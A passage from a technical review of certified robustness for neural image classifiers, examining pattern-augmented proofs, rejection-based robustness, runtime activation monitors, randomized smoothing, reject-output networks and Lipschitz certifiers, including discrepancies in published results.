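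Higher coverage makes a failed input more likely to follow the pattern, and following it makes the certificate informative. An image that does not follow its full class pattern may still follow a minimal one. A quicker test would be to free only the neurons on which the image disagrees with its class pattern and call the verifier once. Geng and colleagues do not report trying this, nor do they report how many images of other digits follow the minimal patterns.

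StochCoarsen is the best compromise on MNIST. It needs about 4% of Coarsen's calls and loses four to six percentage points of coverage. OptAdvPrune needs slightly fewer calls but frees far fewer neurons, only 13 of 712 for the digit 4.

According to the preprint, most of the neurons that remain on MNIST are in the last two of the four hidden layers, where neurons tend to respond to more abstract features. The order of testing may have contributed to this. Neurons that Coarsen tests late are more likely to stay fixed, because by then it has freed others that could have ruled out the same counterexamples. Geng and colleagues give priority to deeper neurons, but it is not clear whether that means testing them first or last.

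### Why do the baseline figures differ?

The published coverage of the full MNIST patterns is well below the 2023 paper's counts, although both use δ = 0.99. The preprint suggests the difference comes from the published table rather than the network.

| Digit | Neurons in both versions | Coverage in the preprint | Coverage as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 80.51% | 71.51% |
| 1 | 745 | 85.11% | 70.11% |
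| 4 | 712 | 80.24% | 75.24% |

The preprint's figures are within about two percentage points of the 2023 counts. The published figures are exactly 9, 15 and 5 points lower than the preprint's, though the patterns have the same number of neurons. The published figures also don't match any whole number of images in the standard test set. MNIST has 980 test images of a 0, and the preprint's 80.51% is 789 of them. The published figure is 71.51%, but 700 images would be 71.43% and 701 would be 71.53%. The published figures for 1 and 4 fail the same check, while the preprint's figures pass it.

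The most likely reason is therefore an error in the published table. Coarsen's own coverage figures are the same in both versions and do match whole numbers of images. With the preprint's baseline, coverage of the digit 0 rises from 789 to 968 images, a gain of 18 percentage points instead of 27. The remaining small difference from the 2023 counts is unexplained.

In the preprint, the OptAdvPrune pattern for the digit 0 covers 71.32% of test images, less than the full pattern's 80.51%. Freeing neurons cannot reduce coverage, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The published version gives the OptAdvPrune figure as 81.32%, exactly 10 points higher.

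The results for the other seven digits are unusable. The preprint says it covers only 0, 1 and 4 because the full patterns for the other digits either timed out or failed verification. The published paper instead cites lack of space and gives the other seven in an appendix. But the appendix entries for 2 and 7 are identical to the preprint's figures for 0, those for 3 and 8 to its figures for 1, and those for 5 and 9 to its figures for 4. The entries for 6 are partly different. Seven separate experiments could not have produced this table. If the preprint's explanation is right, the method currently works on three of the ten digits, because it can shrink a pattern only after the full pattern has been verified.

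### Minimal for this verifier and this time limit

Coarsen keeps a neuron if the verifier finds a counterexample without it or runs out of time. The proof still holds for the resulting pattern, but some of its neurons may be unnecessary. "Minimal" therefore means minimal for Marabou within the time limit. With a faster verifier, Coarsen might remove more neurons from the same pattern.

Timeouts probably become more common as the algorithm proceeds. The digit-0 pattern leaves 273 of the network's 1,024 neurons free at the start and 544 at the end, so the verifier may have twice as many to split. The queries for neurons late in the order are the hardest, and these neurons are the most likely to stay fixed because the verifier runs out of time.

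Timeouts also weaken the argument that one pass is enough. A counterexample shows that a neuron can never be freed, but a neuron whose check timed out might still be freeable, so a second pass with a longer time limit could shrink the pattern further.

Neither version reports how many of the 480 neurons stayed in the pattern because of a timeout. The preprint gives a time limit of ten minutes and the published paper gives five, yet both report the same sizes for Coarsen's patterns. Either the extra five minutes made no difference to any of more than 2,000 queries, or one of the stated limits is wrong. Without a separate count of timeouts, 480 is only an upper limit on the number of neurons this proof needs.

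### How much larger is the certified region?

Geng and colleagues also estimate how much the region of inputs that follow the pattern grows when Coarsen frees neurons. Computing the exact volume is infeasible, so they measure a box instead:

1. Among the training inputs that follow the pattern, choose the most central one, meaning the one whose largest distance to any of the others is smallest.
2. From this point, change one coordinate at a time, up and then down, and find by binary search how far it can go before the input stops following the pattern.
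3. Multiply the widths of these ranges to get the volume of the box.

By this measure, the regions for the digits 0, 1 and 4 grow by factors of about 10^8, 10^6 and 10^9. Small changes in each coordinate's range can produce factors this large. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so widening each range by 2.4% multiplies the volume of the box by about 10^8.

The box can also match the region very poorly, because changing one coordinate at a time never tests combinations of changes. If the region is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the box has twice its area. For the same shape in three dimensions, the box has six times the volume, and in n dimensions the factor is n! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). The box can also be too small, for instance when the region bends around a corner. According to the preprint, a badly placed center strongly biases the estimate. These errors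 might partly cancel when two patterns are compared, but this isn't guaranteed.

The two versions also differ on the breast cancer figures. The preprint reports that the regions grew 58,324-fold for class 0 and 3,054-fold for class 1, while the published table gives 10^5 for both. Coverage is a better measure of usefulness anyway, because most of the volume in image space contains no recognisable images.

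### The VGG-19 patterns

On VGG-19, Geng and colleagues looked only at the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers, but even these were too many to verify. They used OptAdvPrune to estimate which neurons matter for five classes, but skipped the final check that the algorithm needs.

The estimates removed relatively few neurons from the pattern. For box turtles, the pattern shrank from 1,978 neurons to 1,863 and coverage stayed at 39.42%. For acorn squash, it shrank from 1,003 to 823 and coverage fell from 29.23% to 25.68%, which is impossible if the algorithm only frees neurons. The figures for confectionery have the same problem.

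A second heuristic, Gradient Search, gives much smaller patterns. It mainly looks for inputs on which the correct class is barely ahead and a small change in one neuron's output would shift the margin a lot. For box turtles, it kept 611 neurons, and coverage rose to 53.30%. But dropping requirements from a pattern can always raise its coverage, and without a proof we can't tell whether the heuristic dropped too many.

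The evidence that these patterns are meaningful is indirect. Geng and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. They masked all neurons outside the pattern and recomputed the maps. The maps for both the full and the reduced patterns highlighted nearly the same areas as the original network's. This suggests that the patterns retain neurons that matter for recognising the object, but it does not rule out counterexamples that follow the pattern. The only direct test for such counterexamples was a set of attacks, which can find them but cannot prove that none exist.

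## What is guaranteed if an attacker changes the pattern?

A pattern-augmented proof covers only inputs that follow the class pattern, so it no longer applies if an attacker flips even one neuron in that pattern. The system can check the pattern while in use and reject any input that doesn't follow it. This check may stop many attacks, but the proof does not guarantee that it stops all of them.

### A classifier that checks the pattern

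Suppose an operator has a trained network and one pattern per class. An input x′ arrives, which may be a clean image or an attacker's altered version of one. The system handles it as follows:

1. Run the network on x′ and note the predicted class k.
2. Compare the neurons' states with P_k, the pattern of class k.
3. If x′ follows P_k, output k. Otherwise, reject x′.

This takes one run of the network. The system has to use the pattern of the predicted class because the true class is unknown.

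A system that can reject inputs needs its own definition of robustness, and *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives one. A system is robust with rejection at a clean input x and distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every x′ within ε of x, either classifies x′ correctly or rejects it.

Robustness with rejection requires the system to classify the clean input correctly, so a system that rejects everything is not robust in this sense. On MNIST at δ = 0.99, 21.8% of test images do not follow their own class pattern. The system cannot classify these correctly even without an attack, so it can be robust with rejection on at most 78.2% of the test set.

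### What the proof leaves out

For a clean input x of class i, the pattern-augmented proof shows that class i has the highest score for every x′ in B(x, ε) ∩ R(P_i). The system makes an undetected error when it outputs another class j, which happens if x′ follows P_j and the network predicts j. Such an input usually lies outside R(P_i), so the proof for class i does not apply.

This gap is a derivation from the definitions. Geng and colleagues do not discuss it.

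The small network with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 1), which predicts class B above 1.11, shows the problem. Class A's pattern is "h1 active, h2 inactive". Both neurons are active on every input that the network assigns to B, so class B's pattern is "h1 active, h2 active". At x = 0.8 and ε = 0.4, the pattern-augmented proof for class A succeeds, but the system behaves like this:

| Perturbed input | Prediction | Follows the predicted class's pattern | Output | Share of the ball |
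|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.0 | A | yes | A | 75% |
| 1.0 to 1.11 | A | no | rejected | 14% |
| 1.11 to 1.2 | B | yes | B | 11% |

At x = 1.2 both neurons are active, so the system outputs B without warning. In this example, the check accepts every counterexample and rejects only inputs the network classified correctly.

Non-ambiguity, the property that no input follows the patterns of two classes, does not prevent an attacker from changing the pattern. It holds here because A requires h2 to be inactive and B requires it to be active, but the attacker only needs an input that follows B's pattern instead of A's.

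A proof of pattern robustness for the other class even helps the attacker. Geng and colleagues have such a proof for the digit 1, so if an attacker alters a 7 until it follows the pattern for 1, the system is certain to accept it as a 1.

### The proof that would close the gap

To rule out undetected errors, a verifier has to show that no input in the ball both follows another class's pattern and gets that class:

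for every j ≠ i and every x′ in B(x, ε) ∩ R(P_j), f_k(x′) > f_j(x′) for some k ≠ j

The operator must also run the network once on x to confirm that it predicts class i and that x follows P_i. This run and the new proof together establish robustness with rejection. The original pattern-augmented proof for class i, which is not sufficient for this system, is also unnecessary. It rules out inputs that follow P_i but get class j. The system would accept such an input only if it also followed P_j, and the new proof already rules out that case.

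The new proof should not take much more computation than the old one. With ten digits, it needs nine searches, one for each wrong class j. Each search looks for an input that lies in the ball, follows P_j and scores highest on j. A verifier can sometimes finish a search early by showing that no input in the ball follows P_j. Interval bounds are enough for this if some neuron that P_j requires to be active stays inactive throughout the ball.

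Whether the proof succeeds depends on how strict the other patterns are. If the small network has a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(x − 1.5), which has no effect on the scores, and all of class B's training inputs are above 1.5, then class B's pattern also requires h3 to be active. The network still assigns x = 1.2 to B, but h3 is inactive there, so the system rejects it. At x = 0.8, the system is now robust with rejection up to ε = 0.7, although the network alone is robust only up to about 0.31. But the system also rejects any genuine class B input between 1.11 and 1.5.

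This is in tension with the search for minimal patterns. Freeing neurons in P_j lets more genuine images of class j through, but it also enlarges the region in which the system accepts j as an answer, so more attacks may get through too.

Nobody seems to have run the extra proof. Neither paper by Geng and colleagues reports it, and the follow-up defines only the same three pattern properties as the original. A much simpler test would use the counterexamples that Marabou found for three digits when it checked the image of a 1 at ε = 0.2 without a pattern. Running the network on each counterexample would show whether that input follows the pattern of the digit the network predicts. If one did, the system would accept it, and the gap would exist on MNIST as well as in the small example.

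### A trusted sender

The gap exists because the system chooses the pattern from a prediction that the attacker can influence. Suppose instead that a trusted sender has the clean input and attaches the pattern for its class, P_i, in a form that the attacker cannot alter. The receiver then checks the input against P_i, regardless of what the network predicts. If an altered input in the ball follows P_i, the proof guarantees that the network assigns it class i. Otherwise, the receiver rejects it. In the small network, x = 1.2 now arrives with class A's pattern, and the receiver rejects it because h2 is active.

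This closes the gap, and here the pattern-augmented proof is the one the receiver needs. But each class has its own pattern, so the receiver could ignore the image and look up the label from the pattern. The sender could instead send just the label, which takes four bits for ten digits.

The expected class could also come from a second sensor or an earlier video frame. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists comparison with either source as a way to detect perception errors. However, if the system already has another trustworthy source for the class, it can compare that class with the prediction directly and does not need a pattern.

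### How much can rejection help?

Tramèr proved that rejection can at most double the distance at which a system is robust, if computing time is no concern. More precisely, suppose a system is robust with rejection at distance ε on some share of inputs. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2 on at least the same share. It handles an incoming input x̂ like this:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it outputs a class, output that class.
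2. If it rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the class of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the original system is robust with rejection at ε on a clean input x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the system accepts x̂, its answer is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂, because x itself is that close and the system accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, and the system accepts it, so its class is correct.

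In the three-neuron example, the system is robust with rejection at x = 0.8 and ε = 0.7. Suppose the attacker moves the input by 0.35, to 1.15. The network predicts B, and the system rejects the input because h3 is inactive. The new classifier then searches the range from 0.8 to 1.5. In that range, the system accepts only inputs up to 1.0, all of class A, so the new classifier correctly outputs A.

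Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code can correct half as many errors as it can detect. The construction is impractical for real networks because finding an accepted input near x̂ is a hard optimisation problem. Its main use is to check whether a claim about rejection is plausible.

The theorem does not apply to a pattern-augmented certificate on its own, because such a certificate does not establish robustness with rejection. For example, the MNIST certificates at ε = 0.3 do not imply that anyone could build a classifier robust at 0.15. The theorem would apply to any input for which the extra proof also succeeded. It does not apply to the trusted-sender scheme, in which the decision depends on both the received input and a pattern that the attacker cannot change.

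The theorem gives reason to be cautious about expecting a pattern-checking system to be robust with rejection on a large share of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.12, the largest distance in the pattern-augmented proofs. With such a system, one could build a classifier robust at 0.06, or about 15/255. The best classifier that Tramèr tested at the slightly smaller distance of 13/255 withstood attacks on only 44% of images.

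### Rejecting whatever the verifier cannot certify

Tramèr also proved the converse, which is more useful in practice. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system robust with rejection at ε. For each input x̂, the system searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the network classifies differently, and rejects x̂ if there is one.

If the system accepts some x̂ within ε of a clean input x, and the network is robust within ε/2 of x, then the class of x̂ is correct. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. It has the same class as x̂, or the system would have rejected x̂. It also has the correct class, because the network is robust at x.

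The operator can run an ordinary verifier on each incoming input at ε/2 and reject the input if the verifier returns no proof. An incomplete verifier will reject some inputs unnecessarily, but it will not accept an input that should be rejected.

This closes the gap in the original two-neuron network without using a pattern. The network is robust at x = 0.8 for a distance of 0.2, so the system is robust with rejection there for a distance of 0.4. For x = 1.2, the verifier checks the range from 1.0 to 1.4, which contains inputs of both classes, so the system rejects the input.

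However, the system rejects even clean inputs if the verifier can't certify them at ε/2, so its accuracy on clean inputs falls to the certified accuracy at ε/2. It also has to run the verifier on every input, whereas a pattern check needs only the neuron states from an ordinary run of the network.

Some networks are designed to make this check fast, but the program that performs it must also be correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that an attacker could exploit errors in earlier programs of this kind. Many of those programs use approximations that do not guarantee a sound answer. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that it certifies only robust outputs.

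### Fourteen detectors that seemed too good

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors of adversarial inputs, first working out the robust accuracy with rejection that each detector's results implied. Where a publication gave only error rates, Tramèr subtracted from 100% the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly rejects, the share of attacks that it misses, and the classifier's ordinary error rate. This underestimates the implied accuracy if some inputs are counted in more than one of these figures. Tramèr then compared each result with the robust accuracy of the best known robust classifier at half the distance.

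For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. These are the claims that measure distance by the largest change to any pixel:

| Dataset | Distance ε | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection, at least | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
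| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Most designers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which try to fool the classifier but ignore the detector. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks. One MNIST detector, which used a different distance measure, was claimed to be robust at a distance greater than the average gap between a digit and the nearest image of another digit. At that distance, an attacker can often replace the image with a genuine picture of a different digit, which a detector should not reject.

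The argument assumes that unlimited computation at the time of use would not make classifiers far more robust. Tramèr cites evidence, though not proof, that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. The assumption is weaker for certified systems, because brute force could in principle certify any robust network. Even so, the certified results on CIFAR-10 fit the factor of two closely, with 39% at 4/255 for a classifier and 37% at 8/255 for a network trained to reject.

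### Runtime pattern monitors

Researchers checked activation patterns in running systems before anyone used class patterns in robustness proofs. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that stores, for each class, the states of the neurons in one late layer for every correctly classified training image. When a new input arrives, the monitor compares its states with those stored for the predicted class and warns if they differ from every stored list in more than γ neurons. This monitor has the same gap described above, because an attacker can aim for the states stored for the wrong class.

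An MNIST network with 40 monitored neurons misclassifies 119 test images, a count calculated from the published percentages by assuming the standard test set of 10,000.

| Allowed differences γ | Warnings | Warnings on misclassified images | Share of the 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues highlight γ = 2 because the monitor then gives no warning on 99.4% of images, and nearly a third of its warnings are for misclassified images. But it also misses 100 of the 119 errors, all of which occurred without an attacker. In a test on stop signs, the share of warnings that were for misclassified images was higher, at 54.54% for γ = 3, but the percentages fit a sample of 240 images, which would make this 6 of 11 warnings.

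The paper describes the monitor as giving a "sure guarantee", meaning that whenever it issues a warning, the network's states are unlike those stored for the predicted class. The absence of a warning does not guarantee that the answer is right. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2023 tutorial that a monitor cannot check this directly because nobody knows the correct answer while the system is running. The monitor can, however, detect unfamiliar input. In one of the tutorial's examples, a digit classifier was at least 95% confident on about 4,000 of 10,000 pictures of clothing.

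*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) presents a later version of the monitor, designed to reduce false alarms caused by slight changes in lighting and similar noise. The method allows every coordinate of each training input to change by up to Δ and uses interval bounds to find which monitored neurons could change state. It then stores every combination of states that the bounds allow, so the monitor provably never warns about an input within Δ of a training input.

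This guarantee concerns false alarms, and it helps an attacker. If an attacker alters a training image by no more than Δ, the monitor is certain to raise no alarm. This holds even if the prediction changes, because the monitor keeps one set of states for all classes. In the small network, suppose x = 0.8 is a training input and Δ = 0.4. Then h2 could be active or inactive, so the monitor stores both possibilities and accepts x = 1.2.

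The method seems to work for its intended purpose. Cheng tested it on a vehicle on a laboratory race track, where it cut the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. It still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at about the same rate as before.

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) instead uses a monitor that compares each new decision with earlier decisions on similar inputs. The monitor could catch the change from A at 0.8 to B at 1.2 if an earlier input had been near 0.8. It checks a weaker property than robustness over the whole ball, because it covers only inputs that actually arrive. If no similar input came before the attacker's altered image, the monitor would have nothing to compare it with.

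### The attack test on VGG-19

The most direct evidence that patterns can stop attacks comes from the follow-up by Geng and colleagues, who attacked VGG-19 to test the patterns they could not verify. From the five classes with patterns, they selected correctly classified images that followed their class pattern. For each image, they generated 100 adversarial examples with projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two standard methods. Both the full and the reduced patterns rejected every example.

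The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the gap is closed. Geng and colleagues write that they checked the "respective" pattern, which could mean the pattern of the true class or of the predicted class. They probably meant the true class, because an attack can push an image into any of VGG-19's 1,000 classes and the experiment had patterns for only five. If they used the true class, the test resembles the trusted-sender scheme, in which the system already knows the label.

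The attacks also searched for any misclassified image near the original, without trying to match the pattern. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested this way. An attacker who knows about the check would choose a target class j and search for an image that follows P_j and that the network assigns to j. Standard attack methods can do this with a small change. The attacker adds a penalty for each neuron that P_j requires to be active if its input sum is negative, and for each neuron that must be inactive if its input sum is positive. The attack then reduces the total penalty while raising the score of class j.

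It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the patterns being strict. With coverage of only about 40%, the system would reject most genuine images too. Adding random noise of the same size to the selected images would show whether the patterns respond to attacks in particular or to any disturbance. Geng and colleagues report neither this comparison nor the size of the perturbations.

### Can anyone tell whether a pattern is right?

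Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* that activation patterns are tied to one network and hard to validate. Their tool, SpecTRA, instead derives rules from older, trusted algorithms that do the same job as the network. They say that these rules apply to more than one network and that people can check them against their knowledge of the field.

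One of their rules concerns video streaming. If the player has only 4 to 5 seconds of video in reserve and each of the last three segments took at least 2.8 seconds to download, the network must choose one of the two lowest quality settings. An engineer can judge whether this rule is sensible, and can also use such rules to find errors in a network. Chaudhary and colleagues tested three versions of a streaming network against 30 rules, and α,β-CROWN found that the versions violated 20, 22 and 28 of them.

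Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection in *AutoSpec* and add that pattern mining scales poorly to larger models. Their own tool divides the input space into boxes and estimates how often each box's rule holds. With 50,000 examples and 97% observed accuracy, the true accuracy is at least 96.45% with 95% confidence. However, that guarantee applies to typical inputs, not to those an attacker would choose.

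A pattern is meant to describe what one particular network has learned. Geng and colleagues argue that writing a correct specification for images by hand is no easier than programming the classifier directly, so the specification should build on the trained network. SpecTRA needs a trusted older algorithm, which image recognition rarely has. Being tied to one network is not much of a drawback for a monitor, since the operator is monitoring only that network.

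The difficulty of validation matters more when there is an attacker. An engineer can read the streaming rule and notice a dangerous case it permits, but nobody can read a list of 751 neuron states and work out which altered images would follow it. An operator would have reason to trust the check only if there were a proof for the other classes' patterns, or if attacks aimed at those patterns had failed to break the system.

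## What other information or changes can certify a failed input?

A pattern-augmented proof leaves the network unchanged but covers only part of the perturbation ball. Other methods cover the whole ball but change the classifier, the network, or which answers count as acceptable.

Some of these methods instead use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. If each of n coordinates can change by up to ε, the smallest Euclidean ball around the input that contains every allowed perturbation has radius ε·√n. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, √n is about 55, so a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover ε = 8/255.

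### A majority vote under random noise

Randomized smoothing replaces the network's answer with a vote. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs the network on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common class. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The vote then gives the same answer for every input within this Euclidean distance:

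r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because about 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

The formula comes from a worst case. If there are only two classes and the classifier assigns a share pA of the noisy copies to class A, the input is easiest to attack when a flat boundary separates A from B. That boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) away from the input, and moving the input that far reduces A's share to one half. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25·(1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

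Voting removes a counterexample only if the wrong class takes up little of the space around it. In the small network with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 1), class B wins everywhere above 1.11. Noise with σ = 0.2 barely moves this boundary, because about half of the noisy copies of x = 1.11 land on each side, so x = 0.8 still fails at a distance of 0.4. But suppose class B won only between 1.11 and 1.15, and A won everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, only about 2.6% of the noisy copies of x = 0.8 would land in that strip. The certified radius would be about 0.97, and the vote would return A even for inputs inside the strip.

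The method's main strength is that it treats the network as a black box, so it works on networks far too large for branch and bound. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified full-resolution ImageNet classifiers, which no other certified defence could do at the time:

| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
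| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small if an attacker can change every pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 coordinates, so a radius of 0.5 covers changing every coordinate by only about a third of one brightness level.

The certificate also holds only with a stated confidence, because the operator estimates pA from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. It covers only the vote. The original network may still have a counterexample in the same ball, so the operator has to use the vote for every answer, which takes perhaps 1,000 runs of the network each time.

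### Can a neighbour's certificate help?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, try to enlarge a smoothing certificate with information from nearby points. Suppose x1 has a certified radius of r1, and a neighbour x2 with the same class has a larger radius, r2. If the neighbour's certified sphere contains the whole sphere around x1, then no input closer to x1 than this distance can have a different class:

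r′ = r2 − (distance between x1 and x2)

For the input above, r1 is 0.64. If a neighbour 0.1 away has the same class and a radius of 0.8, then r′ = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The input, which failed at a radius of 0.7, now passes. The neighbour's radius is new evidence for the same claim about the same classifier.

However, this can happen only if the estimate at x1 was too low. By the worst-case argument behind the radius formula, moving an input by a distance d lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most d/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most d/σ. The exact radius therefore changes by at most d. If the neighbour's exact radius is 0.8, then the exact radius at x1 is at least 0.7, and the neighbour adds nothing that the exact probabilities at x1 would not already give. (This follows from the formula. Cullen and colleagues do not discuss it in the paper's main text.)

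Estimates can easily be that far off. Suppose 925 of 1,000 noisy copies of x1 get the winning class. The 99.9% confidence lower limit is then about 0.90, which gives the radius of 0.64. With 100,000 copies and the same share of wins, the lower limit would be about 0.922 and the radius 0.71, so x1 would pass at 0.7 without using a neighbour.

Searching among neighbours can also raise the chance of relying on an overestimate. If each estimate has a 0.1% chance of being too high, the best of 20 has up to a 2% chance, so the search needs a correction for the final certificate to keep its stated confidence. The paper's main text does not discuss such a correction.

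One refinement in the paper can give a real gain by excluding points with pixel values below 0 or above 1, which an attacker can't use. If the point on the neighbour's sphere closest to x1 is one of these, the nearest point an attacker could reach is further away. Another refinement combines the spheres of two neighbours.

Cullen and colleagues report that their methods enlarged the certificates of more than 80% of inputs on Tiny ImageNet, by 5% on average. A 5% increase would raise a radius from 0.64 to 0.67, which still fails at 0.7. With 1,000 noisy copies, an ordinary certificate took 0.12 seconds per image, while the simple neighbour search took between 1.1 and 2.9 seconds and the two-neighbour version took up to 8 seconds. Since some of the gain may be estimation error, an operator should first try using the extra time to run more noisy copies of the original input.

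### Networks trained to reject

A second approach changes which answers count as acceptable. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, add an output to the network that means "reject". They then train the network so that every input in the ball gets either the correct class or a rejection. Write f_y for the score of the correct class and f_a for the reject score. The verifier has to prove:

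max(f_y(x′), f_a(x′)) ≥ f_k(x′) for every x′ in the ball and every wrong class k

This condition is easier to meet than plain verification, which requires f_y alone to beat every f_k. Because rejection is one of the network's own outputs, the proof fully covers the deployed system, unlike a pattern-augmented proof. It rules out undetected errors, which are inputs on which a wrong class beats both f_y and f_a.

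For example, we can add a reject output with the score 7·ReLU(x − 0.9) to the small network. Class A then has the highest score up to x = 1.05, the reject output from there to about 1.23, and class B above that. For x = 0.8 and ε = 0.4, the ball ends at 1.2, where the scores are 1.2 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.1 for reject. The network therefore rejects the former counterexample, and the proof succeeds. But it now also rejects genuine inputs of both classes between 1.05 and 1.23.

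To check the condition, the verifier uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. It computes a lower bound on a weighted average of f_y − f_k and f_a − f_k over the ball and looks for the weights that make this bound highest. If the bound is at least zero, the condition holds. Interval bounds are enough for this step, so it is fast enough to use during training.

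*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to several reject outputs. In its one-dimensional example, clean inputs cluster around 0 and adversarial ones around −10 and 10. A single linear reject output can cut off only one side, so the error is 34%. With two, the error falls below 10%. But several reject outputs may become redundant during training. On CIFAR-10, a shallow network with ten reject outputs did worse than one with a single reject output until the researchers added a penalty for leaving any of them unused.

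These are their CIFAR-10 results for deeper networks, converted from error rates:

| ε | Reject outputs | Verifier | Standard accuracy | Proved correct or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | none | intervals | 49.49% | 31.56% |
| 8/255 | one | intervals | 44.40% | 36.37% |
| 8/255 | several | intervals | 43.28% | 38.55% |
| 8/255 | several | β-CROWN | 43.28% | 42.45% |
| 16/255 | none | intervals | 31.03% | 21.88% |
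| 16/255 | one | intervals | 33.63% | 32.08% |
| 16/255 | several | intervals | 33.75% | 35.43% |
| 16/255 | several | β-CROWN | 33.75% | 37.19% |

In the last two rows, the proved share is higher than the standard accuracy, so it cannot be certified accuracy in the usual sense. The ball includes the clean image, so if the proof succeeds for an image that the network does not classify correctly, the network must be rejecting that image. This happens for at least 3.4% of all test images in the last row, and it may also happen in the other rows with reject outputs. A network that rejected everything would score 100% by this measure but zero under Tramèr's definition of robustness with rejection.

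The gain over networks without a reject output is also modest by current standards. At 8/255, the best result with reject outputs is 7 points above the certified accuracy of the narrower CIFAR-10 network that Kaulen tested for the 2026 competition. The gap is smaller if some of the proved images are clean images that the network rejects. The network with reject outputs also has a standard accuracy 14 points lower than the one Kaulen tested.

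Some loss of performance on unperturbed inputs appears to be unavoidable. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) shows that a two-class classifier with an option to abstain can become more robust only by performing worse on unperturbed inputs, however it chooses which inputs to reject.

### Comparing the margin with a Lipschitz bound

A globally robust network answers only if its margin is large enough to rule out any change of class nearby. For each pair of classes i and j, the operator computes a Lipschitz bound L_ij once. It is an upper limit on how fast the difference between the two scores can change per unit of Euclidean distance, anywhere in the input space. If the network predicts class j, the answer is certified at distance ε when:

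f_j(x) − f_i(x) > ε·L_ij for every other class i

Otherwise the system rejects the input. The check needs only the scores and a few multiplications, regardless of the network's size. An input that fails at ε may still pass at ε/2. Passing at ε/2 gives robustness with rejection at ε, by Tramèr's argument about halved distances.

Tobler and colleagues compute L_ij one layer at a time. For every layer except the last, they find the operator norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can increase the distance between two inputs. ReLU never increases that distance. They multiply these norms together, then multiply the result by the length of the difference between the last layer's weight vectors for the two classes.

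In an ordinary network, this bound is usually far too large to be useful. For the small network, the first layer stretches distances by up to √2, and the last layer's weight difference, (1, −10), has a length of about 10.05, so the bound is their product, about 14.2. At x = 0.8 the margin is 0.8, so the check certifies a distance of 0.8/14.2, or about 0.06, although the network is robust up to 0.31. Even the exact maximum slope, 9, would certify only 0.09, because a global bound must allow for the steepest slope anywhere. The method therefore depends on training that keeps the bounds small.

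It also depends on the program that computes the bounds. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed globally robust networks in 2021, and Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the researchers' certifier accept answers that were not robust:

- **Small weights.** To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a small constant during one step, which made it underestimate the bounds of networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network, repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which left its behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 1.58. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of the test images that it had certified.
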